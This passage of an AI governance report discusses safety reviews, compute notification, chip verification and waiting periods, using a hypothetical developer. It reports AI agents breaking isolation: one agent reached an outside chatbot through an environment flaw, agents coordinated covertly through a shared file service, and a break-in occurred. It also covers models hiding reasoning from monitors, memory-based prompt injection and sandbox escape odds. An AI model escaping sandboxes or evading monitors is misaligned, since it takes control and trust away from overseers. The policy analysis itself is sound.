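But a change within a stage may not trigger a stage review. If employees already use a model, OpenAI could give it a memory or connect a hundred copies of it without moving it to a new stage. The July break-in at Hugging Face also happened during research, before the model would have reached the first of these reviews. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring. On 20 September, an agent that was meant to have no internet access used a flaw in the training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged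 it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The company also reviews its own decisions. The Safety Advisory Group may check them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider has to agree before a model moves to the next stage. A law could use the same stages and require the developer to notify its embedded evaluators before each move.

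### Design choices that could trigger a review

Developers, regulators and researchers have proposed or already use several kinds of design change as triggers for reopening a review. Each can make an earlier review misleading even if the developer uses little or no extra training compute.

A new training method can give a model habits that earlier tests were not designed to detect. For instance, if a developer begins to reward only correct final answers, the model may learn to leave its real reasoning out of the text that monitors read. Under the European code, a developer has to reassess its whole safety framework if a coming change in how it develops models could make the risks unacceptable. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, arguing that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier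 reinforcement-learning run. By that standard, Larkfield's round would need new documentation even if it used an old method.

If a model has live internet access, a mistake inside the company could become an attack on somebody else. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A regulator that made internet access a trigger for reopening a review would still have to define it narrowly, because a model that reads saved copies of web pages can do much less harm than one that can fill in forms, send messages and log in to other computers.

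Persistent memory matters because testers normally start each session with the model's memory empty. A malicious web page could plant an instruction that the model saves on Monday and follows on Thursday, when nobody is looking at the page. Stored files can also let separate agents coordinate. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used an internal service called Artifactory as a message board by writing files to it, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Nobody had given them a shared memory, so a trigger tied to the launch of a memory feature would have missed this coordination.

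Large teams of agents can do things that a single copy cannot, but they are also more likely to produce a rare failure. OpenAI cited the size of its research teams as one reason for strict controls, giving the example of 10,000 agents it had set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to escape its sandbox during a task. A tester who ran 100 copies would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing an attempt, but a team of 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of making at least one. These figures assume that the agents act independently, which agents that share messages probably don't.

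A model used for AI research can pass its flaws on to its successors, because it helps write their training code and choose their data. This use also makes reviews at fixed intervals less protective. If AI help doubles the pace of research, as much changes in six months as once did in a year.

Releasing a model's weights is different because the developer cannot reverse it. Larkfield can withdraw a bad patch or disconnect its agents, but it cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Any full review therefore has to happen before the release, and the evaluators should test the model with its refusals trained away, since users can train them away too.

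### Models that learn while people use them

Continual learning would cause more trouble than any of these. A model with this ability would update itself as people used it, instead of staying fixed until its developer retrained it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) distinguishes this ability from the memory features that companies already sell, which store information about a user and feed it into later sessions. The coding company Cursor comes closer to continual learning, since it updates one of its models several times a day. But as of December 2025, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use as a person does.

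Such learning could give the model a new ability, like carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back a tendency that the developer had removed. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company retrains the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent has little chance of understanding the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model.

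If every customer's copy learns separately, there are at least as many models as customers. Training compute is then a weaker guide to what any one copy can do, and a review before release covers only the original model, from which each copy soon diverges. Wilf-Townsend points out that rules for companies would also be less effective, because they focus on what a developer does before the model reaches its users.

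How bad this gets depends largely on where the copies run. If Larkfield hosted every copy on its own computers, it could test a sample each week and restore an earlier version of any that had changed too much. It could also limit what the copies could learn. If customers kept the copies on their own machines, nobody could do any of this without access to those machines. Even on Larkfield's computers, close monitoring would mean reading customers' work, and it costs money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers.

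A sensible trigger would reopen the review when a developer first lets a model learn during use. Evaluators would review the learning process and its limits, and would have to observe what happens when someone deliberately tries to teach a test copy something dangerous.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a process for AI software that changes after approval. A medical device maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which asks the agency to approve some future changes along with the device.

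Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan for AI software has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out a protocol for making, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the data the manufacturer will use and the results each new version must achieve. A manufacturer that follows an approved plan can release the new version without another application. If it departs from the plan, the ordinary rules apply again.

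Suppose a program looks for lung tumours in images from two brands of scanner. Its maker might get advance approval to retrain it for a third brand if the new version finds at least as many tumours in a set of images kept back for testing. That approval would not cover diagnosing heart disease, because the program has to keep its intended use.

Larkfield could use such a plan for safety patches. It might promise to use less than 10^23 FLOP for all patches under the plan, add no tools or new access, and train the model only to refuse dangerous requests more often. Each patched version would have to pass an agreed set of tests with no rise in its scores for hacking or biology, and Larkfield would keep the old version ready in case the new one caused problems. A patch of 10^22 FLOP would fit the plan, so Larkfield could release it the same day instead of leaving a known flaw open for the 31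 weeks calculated earlier.

The method would work less well for bigger changes to a general-purpose model. Lark has millions of uses that no test set could fully cover, whereas a tumour detector has one purpose and doctors can find out whether its answers were right. If the regulator approved a plan that allowed "further reinforcement learning to improve reasoning", it would be approving abilities that nobody could describe in advance. To approve any plan, the regulator would need a list of prohibited side effects, tests that reliably detect them, and a point at which permission ends.

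The FDA's guidance could also help with continual learning, because in it the agency asks manufacturers to explain whether updates happen automatically and whether every copy receives the same ones. An AI regulator could approve a range within which a customer's copy may change. The regulator would first need a good way to measure how much a copy had changed, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a tumour detector.

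### Screening questions from nuclear power

American nuclear plants handle unplanned changes with a set of written questions. Every plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and the accidents its designers considered. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can make a change without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change leaves the plant's technical specifications alone and the operator can answer "no" to all eight questions.

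Four of the questions cover dangers already in the report. The operator has to say whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either one. Two more cover new dangers, either an accident of a different type or a malfunction with a different result. Another covers the limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last is whether the operator has departed from the calculation method used in the original safety analysis, since a new method could make a plant look safer when it hadn't improved.

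If any answer is "yes", the operator needs a licence amendment before it makes the change. Otherwise it can go ahead, but it must keep its written reasons and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. In practice, engineers first quickly screen out changes that could not affect anything in the safety analysis.

The phrase "more than a minimal increase" dates from a 1999 reform. Before that, any increase counted, however small. The Environmental Protection Agency had the same problem with "any physical change" at power plants. Guidance endorsed by the NRC now defines some of the terms numerically. For example, a change that at least doubles the likelihood of a malfunction is generally more than minimal.

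The outcome still depends on the engineers who answer the questions. Around 2010, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant and handled much of the redesign under 50.59. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in the company's screening.

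For AI, the first thing missing is the safety analysis report. Evaluators can't say whether a change creates a new kind of accident unless somebody has written down which kinds the last review considered and what it assumed about the model's access and safeguards. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposes for reinforcement learning could grow into such a document. Frequencies are a bigger problem, because nobody can say with any confidence how often a model will try to escape its sandbox. A usable version would ask about facts and assumptions:

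1. Could the change give the model a dangerous ability that the last review did not find?
2. Does it let the model reach computers, people or information that the review assumed it could not reach?
3. Does it weaken a safeguard on which the review relied?
4. Does it make the earlier tests or the current monitoring less reliable?
5. Would the developer be unable to undo it?

### Larkfield's five changes in one table

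If the answer to all five questions is "no", Larkfield only has to keep a record. A "perhaps" leads to a short test aimed at that question. A clear "yes" leads to a full review of everything the change affects. The compute-only rule in the table is based on the European one-third test but applies to the original developer, unlike the test in European law.

| Change | Answer to the questions | Compute-only rule | Design-based rule | Both rules together |
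|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | No to all, if it follows an approved change plan | Nothing | Record | Record |
| Reinforcement-learning round | Perhaps a new ability | Full review | Short test | Full review |
| Persistent memory | Perhaps; the earlier tests began with an empty memory | Nothing | Short test | Short test |
| Small model trained on Lark's outputs | Perhaps; Lark's skills may have passed on without its safeguards | Nothing | Short test | Short test |
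| Live internet access for internal agents | Yes; they can reach other companies' computers | Nothing | Full review | Full review |

The two rules give a different result in every row. The compute-only rule flags just one of the five changes and misses internet access, which is probably the most dangerous. But the design-based rule underrates the reinforcement-learning round if Larkfield has used the same method before. The design would then not be new, even though the round used 42 percent as much compute as the whole first run. That is a good reason to keep a compute limit as a backstop, even in a scheme that relies mainly on design changes.

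Under the combined table, two of the five changes need a full review. That would be far too many if other developers' changes looked like Larkfield's, because ten teams had time for full reviews of only about 6 percent of later versions. If teams could reuse earlier results and review only what had changed, in two weeks instead of six, the same spare time would cover about 19 percent. Larkfield's list is also unusual, because most changes to a model are small patches and unfinished versions that never leave the laboratory.

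The short tests are the weakest part of the scheme. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after staff use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Models can also sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI therefore uses several other methods alongside fixed tests, including monitoring during training and staff use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). For Larkfield's memory feature, a two-day check could replay a month of one employee's work with the memory switched on. That would be slower than a standard set of questions, but it might find a problem that built up between sessions.

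There is a fair argument for reviewing more than the table requires. If short tests miss one dangerous change in three, relying on them could let through changes that a full review might have caught. The best response is to send a change to full review after an alert from the monitoring system, an unexpected jump in a test score or a near miss, even if the change passed the short test the week before.

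### How small steps and vague words defeat the table

Larkfield could divide its reinforcement-learning round into five smaller ones of 2 x 10^24 FLOP. Each would be about 8 percent of the first run, well under a third, so the compute rule would never apply. Larkfield might do this without meaning to avoid a review, since developers often train in short rounds and test between them. Adding up all training since the last full review would fix this, because the fifth round would take the total to 10^25 FLOP, over the limit of 8 x 10^24.

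Test scores can drift in the same way. Suppose a new version counts as "similarly safe" if it scores no more than one point above the previous version on a hacking test. After 20 versions, the model could score 20 points higher than the one evaluators reviewed. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that had a full review.

Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. One team at Larkfield might test the memory feature offline, while another tests internet access with the memory switched off. Neither team would see an agent read a hostile web page, save the page's instructions and act on them a week later. So when Larkfield answers the five questions, it should describe the whole system as it will run after the change, including everything it has added since the last review.

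The drawback of adding up every change is that even trivial ones eventually bring the total to the limit. That is tolerable if a full review resets the count and reuses earlier results that still hold. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to hold back small repairs as the total nears the limit, as the owners of old power plants held back modifications.

Vague words are harder to fix than arithmetic. Larkfield could honestly call internet access "an upgrade to the search tool", much as Boeing played down MCAS. Asking whether a change is "material" invites that kind of description, but an engineer can check the network settings to see whether an agent can send data to a computer outside the company. Some questions, such as whether a change could give the model a dangerous ability, will always require judgement. For those, a regulator can publish worked examples and update them after each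 disputed case. It can also require a named employee to sign the written reasons, and it can let embedded evaluators move a change into a higher group. If the developer disagrees, it should have to wait for the regulator's decision, except on an urgent safety patch.

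## Notifying a regulator of a training run and checking the report

An evaluator can't sort the changes to a model that is unknown outside the company, so the regulator needs a way to learn that the model exists. The least burdensome way is notification, because the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

### What a notice achieves without approval

Notice before training starts gives the regulator months to ask questions, arrange access and find evaluators with the right skills. If officials first hear of Lark on the day Larkfield releases it, a six-week review will end six weeks after the public gets the model. The regulator can also compare notices and choose which companies to examine. It might look only briefly at a company's fifth model of a familiar kind, but visit an unknown company planning its first large run.

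The European Union uses this system, so Larkfield needs no European official's consent to train or release Lark. But since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as a Chinese news report explains (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Three weeks later the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

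Without notices, officials depend on what companies choose to announce. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Officials could have learned from a training notice that a powerful unreleased model existed, although the notice would not have described the break-in.

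Companies also have less reason to evade a notice than a review. By the earlier formula, a company gains by skipping a review when V × T exceeds p × F, but a notice involves no wait, so T is zero. Larkfield might still hide Lark to escape the duties that follow a notice. Suppose those duties cost $2 million and Larkfield has $600 million in annual revenue. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that European fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, so Larkfield risks a fine of about $18 million. Reporting costs less on average than hiding Lark if the chance of discovery is above one in nine. A regulator that never checks its reports may not be able to keep the chance that high.

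A useful notice would contain:

- the developer's name and a person who can answer questions;
- the expected training compute and how the developer counted it;
- the number and type of chips, where they are and who owns them;
- the planned start and end of the run;
- the date when staff will first use the model, and what they will let it reach.

The developer has to settle most of the notice's contents to book the chips, so it can send the notice before the first large run begins. It should send an update if the expected total compute crosses a legal threshold or if staff will start using the model earlier than planned. The details about the chips are easy to leave out, but nobody can check the compute figure without them.

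### The European two-week rule

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the systemic-risk threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually learn this before they cross, because they plan large runs and reserve chips long in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the first large run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if a longer run or a later round of reinforcement learning will take the model over the threshold.

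The required notice contains only the compute estimate, given to two significant figures (such as 2.4 x 10^25 FLOP), and a description of how the developer reached it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, Larkfield would submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform that also handles incident reports and safety frameworks. Larkfield could attach an argument that Lark was not among the most advanced models, including forecast test scores if training had not finished. If the Commission agreed, Larkfield would have to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts.

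If the Commission discovers a model it should have been notified about, it can fine the developer and treat the other duties as having applied since the model met the condition. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so competitors and journalists may notice if one is missing.

The rule has gaps. A developer that budgets 9.5 x 10^24 FLOP while privately expecting to extend the run can claim that it only learned the run would cross the threshold when it approved the extension. The duty is also part of a law about models on the European market, so a developer that meant to keep a model for its own research could argue that it didn't have to notify anyone. And the notice doesn't have to include where the chips are or when staff will start using the model, so officials who want this information have to ask for it.

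### California's publication duties

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) relies on publication instead and does not require developers to announce a training run. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

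Training compute is not on the list. A company that calculates that it used 9 x 10^25 FLOP to train a model publishes nothing under the law, and no official sees the calculation. Large developers also decide for themselves, in their published safety frameworks, when a change is substantial enough to need a new report.

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries, which the public doesn't receive, are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are the closest thing California has to early notice, since staff usually use a model before customers do.

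Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the general approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Companies don't have to disclose how much training compute they used, so government bodies have no figure to verify.

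### Lark's training run on a timeline

Suppose Larkfield settles its compute plan for Lark 30 days before training starts. The first run lasts 112 days, staff begin using the model on day 130, and Larkfield releases it to the public on day 200. Lark stays below 10^26 FLOP, so California's law requires nothing at any point. The last column therefore shows a hypothetical run on the same schedule by a company with $600 million in revenue, using five times as many chips and a total of 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP.

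| Day | Event | European Union, for Lark | California, for the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Larkfield estimates the total | Two weeks start | Nothing |
| −16 | | Last day to notify | Nothing |
| 0 | Training begins | Larkfield keeps track of the total | Larkfield becomes a large frontier developer and needs a published safety framework |
| 47 | Lark passes 10^25 FLOP | No new notice | Nothing |
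| 130 | Staff start using the model | Risk assessment continues | Summaries of internal-use risk, usually every three months |
| 200 | Public release | Technical documentation ready | Transparency report |

The European rule on foreseeable crossings brings Larkfield's notice forward by 11 weeks. Without it, the duty would begin only when a model crossed the threshold, and Larkfield could wait until day 61. With the earlier notice, the AI Office would hear about Lark 128 days before the first run ended, long enough to prepare a review and carry out part of it on early checkpoints.

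In California, the first summary covering the larger model could arrive around day 220, three months after staff began using it and almost three weeks after its release. An established developer that already sends quarterly summaries might mention the model sooner. The state would learn from the safety framework that Larkfield was working at the frontier, but not what it was training.

### Registries, cloud companies and an abandoned American rule

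*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would register each qualifying model before deploying it, without needing a licence. Each entry would give the model's size, training and post-training compute, data, hardware, security measures and test results, and describe its design in general terms. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They could also group models into families and keep full records for only the most capable. Larkfield, for example, might list its small model in the Lark family.

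The proposal relies mainly on customers for enforcement. Businesses would have to check that a frontier model was on the register before using it, which would make an unregistered model hard to sell. Fines based on turnover would be a secondary measure. But a model used only inside the company that built it has no customers to check the register, so Larkfield could run its internal agents for months before the registry's staff learned of them. McKernon and colleagues point out that other industries already have to do more. For example, European law makes companies register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, with safety data.

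Cloud companies could give notice when a developer doesn't. A "know your customer" rule, like those for banks, would make them verify the identity, owners and stated purpose of anyone renting large numbers of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) attributes one version of this idea to Egan and Heim. In that version, the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at their code or data, and issues a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours, so a provider might ask questions at 2 million and inform the regulator at 4 million. A customer could avoid both warnings by dividing the work equally among four providers, unless the providers shared their totals.

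The United States once planned to use several of these sources. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on large training runs and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the combined rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips. It also told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training large models. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would have covered companies' plans, so officials might have learned of a run even earlier than under the European rule.

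President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and the federal government has not replaced the reporting duty. Ansari takes the order as evidence that compute reporting is administratively workable. The evidence is weak because the order lasted only fifteen months, and in that time nobody tested whether companies' figures were accurate.

### Checking the figure with bills and chip registers

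The European notice, the registry and the abandoned American rule all start from a compute figure reported by the developer. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on such figures, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

Cloud bills are the easiest records to check first, because providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Lark's bill would list 20,000 A100 chips for 112 days. At full rated speed, those chips could have performed 6.0 x 10^25 FLOP, so the first run must have stayed below California's threshold, provided that Larkfield trained in the usual 16-bit number format. To stay below the European threshold, the chips would have had to average less than 17 percent of their rated speed, which would be very poor for a run of this kind. An official could work out both results without knowing anything about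 Lark's design.

It is harder to know how Larkfield used the chips for the rest of the year. If it rents them for all twelve months, it pays for 175 million chip-hours, and Lark's first run uses 54 million. At 40 percent utilisation, the other 121 million would be enough for a secret run of 5.5 x 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the size of the declared one. Larkfield would probably say that it used the time to serve customers and run experiments, and that would probably be true.

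Software can help distinguish training from other work by its patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites programs that identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Most of their alarms could still be false if few jobs are training. For example, if a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training, a program that is right 95 percent of the time about each kind flags 19 training jobs and 49 others. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work.

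Cloud bills also leave out chips that developers own. To track those, a regulator would need a register that records each advanced chip's path from the factory to its owner. This is practical because few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms produce the memory AI chips need.

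A trusted server can also gather evidence of a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining such a system, with several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years. The register and the location checks would show how much computing Larkfield could have done, but not which models it trained.

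### Shavit's scheme for testing a training history

Yonadav Shavit, who defended FLOP-based rules in the 2026 debate, had earlier proposed a way to find out what chips were training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named the paper after a DeepMind language model. For Larkfield, the scheme would work like this:

1. From time to time, firmware on each chip takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. It records a hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, and stores it or sends it to a server that inspectors trust.
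2. Larkfield keeps a "training transcript", a record detailed enough to repeat the run. It includes the code, the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their hashes. Larkfield has to show where each snapshot belongs in a declared training run.
4. Inspectors test the answer by repeating part of the training from an earlier checkpoint. They should get nearly the same weights, though small rounding differences between chips can prevent an exact match. They do this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.
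5. The regulator tracks chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock without these logs.

Chips serving customers would repeatedly log the same finished weights, which Larkfield could easily explain. A secret training run would leave snapshots that didn't match any training history Larkfield had declared. A run that Larkfield had reported as shorter than it was would also leave unmatched snapshots, from the weeks missing from its report.

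Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose each test uses one snapshot, drawn at random from a year's logs. The chance that it comes from a secret run is f, the run's share of all the chip time. After n tests, the chance of having drawn at least one such snapshot is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

For Larkfield's 20,000 A100 chips, working all year at 40 percent utilisation, this gives:

| Size of the secret run | Share of chip time | Tests needed for a 90% chance of detection |
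|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 12.7% | 17 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.27% | 181 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.127% | 1,812 |

Large training runs are easy to catch because they must use a lot of chip time. Even one test a month would have about an 80 percent chance of finding the largest run in the table within a year. Detection is harder across a whole country. Among a million H100 chips, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 0.1 percent of the chip time, and inspectors would need about 2,900 tests. They could reduce that number by focusing on owners with enough chips for such a run.

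The table also assumes that inspectors always recognise a forged training transcript. If forgeries fooled them half the time, they would need 36 tests instead of 17 to catch the largest run. A developer might invent a plausible series of training steps that ended in the right weights, and there is no proven, efficient way to prevent this. Shavit called developing secure and efficient tests "an important avenue for future work".

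### What two surveys from 2026 consider ready

Ansari's survey, from April 2026, rates 20 hardware methods for governing AI. These are the ones most useful for checking a developer's report:

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; recognising training when the cloud company cooperates; coarse monitoring of electricity use; inspecting data centres |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Verifying cloud customers; registering chips; locating chips by timing their replies |
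| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters on chips; Shavit's scheme; using a secure section of the chip to prove what it ran |
| Speculative | Starting a large run only after several parties approve it cryptographically |

A national regulator can therefore already do a lot. Larkfield is a commercial company and is unlikely to open its chips with laboratory tools to falsify a log. A hostile government might try, but even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari thinks treaty hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

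H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chips' owner can access them through the firmware. According to an estimate in the survey, a secure version could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will need less than 10^25 before secure counters are common.

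The second survey, from July, covers eight proposals for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track new chips and prevent violations in facilities they already monitor. Their view sounds more optimistic than Ansari's ratings, largely because they allow inspectors to shut down a facility if no other measure gives enough certainty. A treaty might permit that, but a national regulator could hardly shut down a data centre because it doubted one company's paperwork.

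Researchers are much less confident about finding hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100 chips, which uses around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from one open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a determined government might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

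Only four of the eight proposals set a threshold. They would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting at 10^22 FLOP in one case and 10^25 in the other two. The choice of limit largely determines whether a hidden site could break the treaty, as these times at 40 percent utilisation show:

| Runs prohibited above | Number of proposals | Time to reach the limit on 10,000 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
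|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 8 years | 80 years |

Enforcing a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would depend on finding sites that satellites probably can't see. A ban above 10^27 would be far easier to enforce, but it would permit almost every model that companies have trained so far, and better algorithms would make models trained below the limit more capable each year.

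### Secrecy, cost, central control and scattered runs

Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality. An early notice reveals to officials how large a company's next model will be, which is information its competitors would want. Detailed checks may also expose customers' work, and Ansari sees an unavoidable tension between perfect privacy and perfect verification. The first checks, though, use figures that a cloud company already has. California exempts reports on internal use from public-records requests and limits access to officials who need them. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would work with hashes and a neutral cluster, and would not take the model away. A leak is still possible, so regulators should ask for compute totals and chip locations first, and for training data only when they find a discrepancy.

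A notice takes a few hours of staff time, but testing a training history is more expensive. Suppose inspectors repeat one hour of training for each of 17 snapshots from Lark. That would take 340,000 chip-hours, or $680,000 at $2 an hour, and occupy 1,000 chips for two weeks. Larkfield would also need to store its checkpoints. Saving one every hour, at about 12 bytes per parameter, would fill 6,500 terabytes and cost roughly $130,000 a month at $20 a terabyte. Lark's first run cost about $108 million in chip time, so the testing would add less than 1 percent. The expense would be harder for a small company with a small run to bear, which is another reason to limit such tests to large runs.

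Civil-liberties groups and smaller countries have more to fear from central control. An oppressive government could misuse a register of chips, and large AI companies could lobby for rules that kept out newcomers. Four of the eight treaty proposals include switches for disabling chips remotely, and countries that import chips may not accept a foreign government having that power. Some proposals would require several governments to consent, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Checking Larkfield's compute total requires none of this. A law can allow officials to read a chip's records while forbidding them to control the chip, so the objection to central control is much stronger against the treaties than against domestic reporting.

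Training split across many sites may be the most difficult problem in the long term. Larkfield could divide Lark's first run among 20 sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site would perform only 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, so no single provider would notice that the whole run was above the European threshold, and satellites would probably miss all the sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. In one case, the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise.

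If Larkfield scattered its chips, it would still know the combined total and be legally required to report it, but a false report would be harder to catch. Cloud companies could respond by sharing customers' totals, and a chip register would count Larkfield's chips wherever they were. These measures should work against most companies for now, since scattered runs have so far produced models with at most a twentieth of Lark's active parameters. Ansari warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if methods for scattered training keep improving.

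## Using waiting periods and compute caps in place of reviews

Several proposals from late 2026 try to avoid the need for skilled judgement in testing a model, classifying a change or checking a training record. A waiting period bars some uses of a new model for a fixed time, however safe or dangerous the model is. A compute cap limits how much of its computing a company may use for research. No jurisdiction had enacted either by early December 2026, though Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a short waiting period.

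### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a broader effort to pace development. The speed limit is a waiting period and belongs to the same law as the reviews, so Amodei means them to work together.

Amodei's proposal is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used its models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that model the next, without any human involvement. Amodei would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to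 Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period, starting when it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The experiment is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

Suppose a developer needs each model's help to build the next one. If building a model takes B days and the wait lasts W days, the developer gets through 365/(B + W) generations a year:

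| Days to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Without a waiting period, a developer that cut its building time from 90 days to 10 would produce nine times as many generations. With a 60-day wait, it would produce about twice as many, and no further speed-up could take it much above six generations a year. So the rule restrains a developer most when AI does most of the research. The table overstates the slowdown, because researchers can keep using an older model while they wait and can make each generation a bigger step.

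Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants it to slow down. In its model, the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

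Another of Anthropic's steps looks much smaller under the same model. The company delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues during the delay. Both could be right, since a company can give up a good part of its lead without slowing the field much.

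### What SB 27 would require

California's Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put a waiting period and a cap into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists state attorney general Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, among the bill's sponsors.

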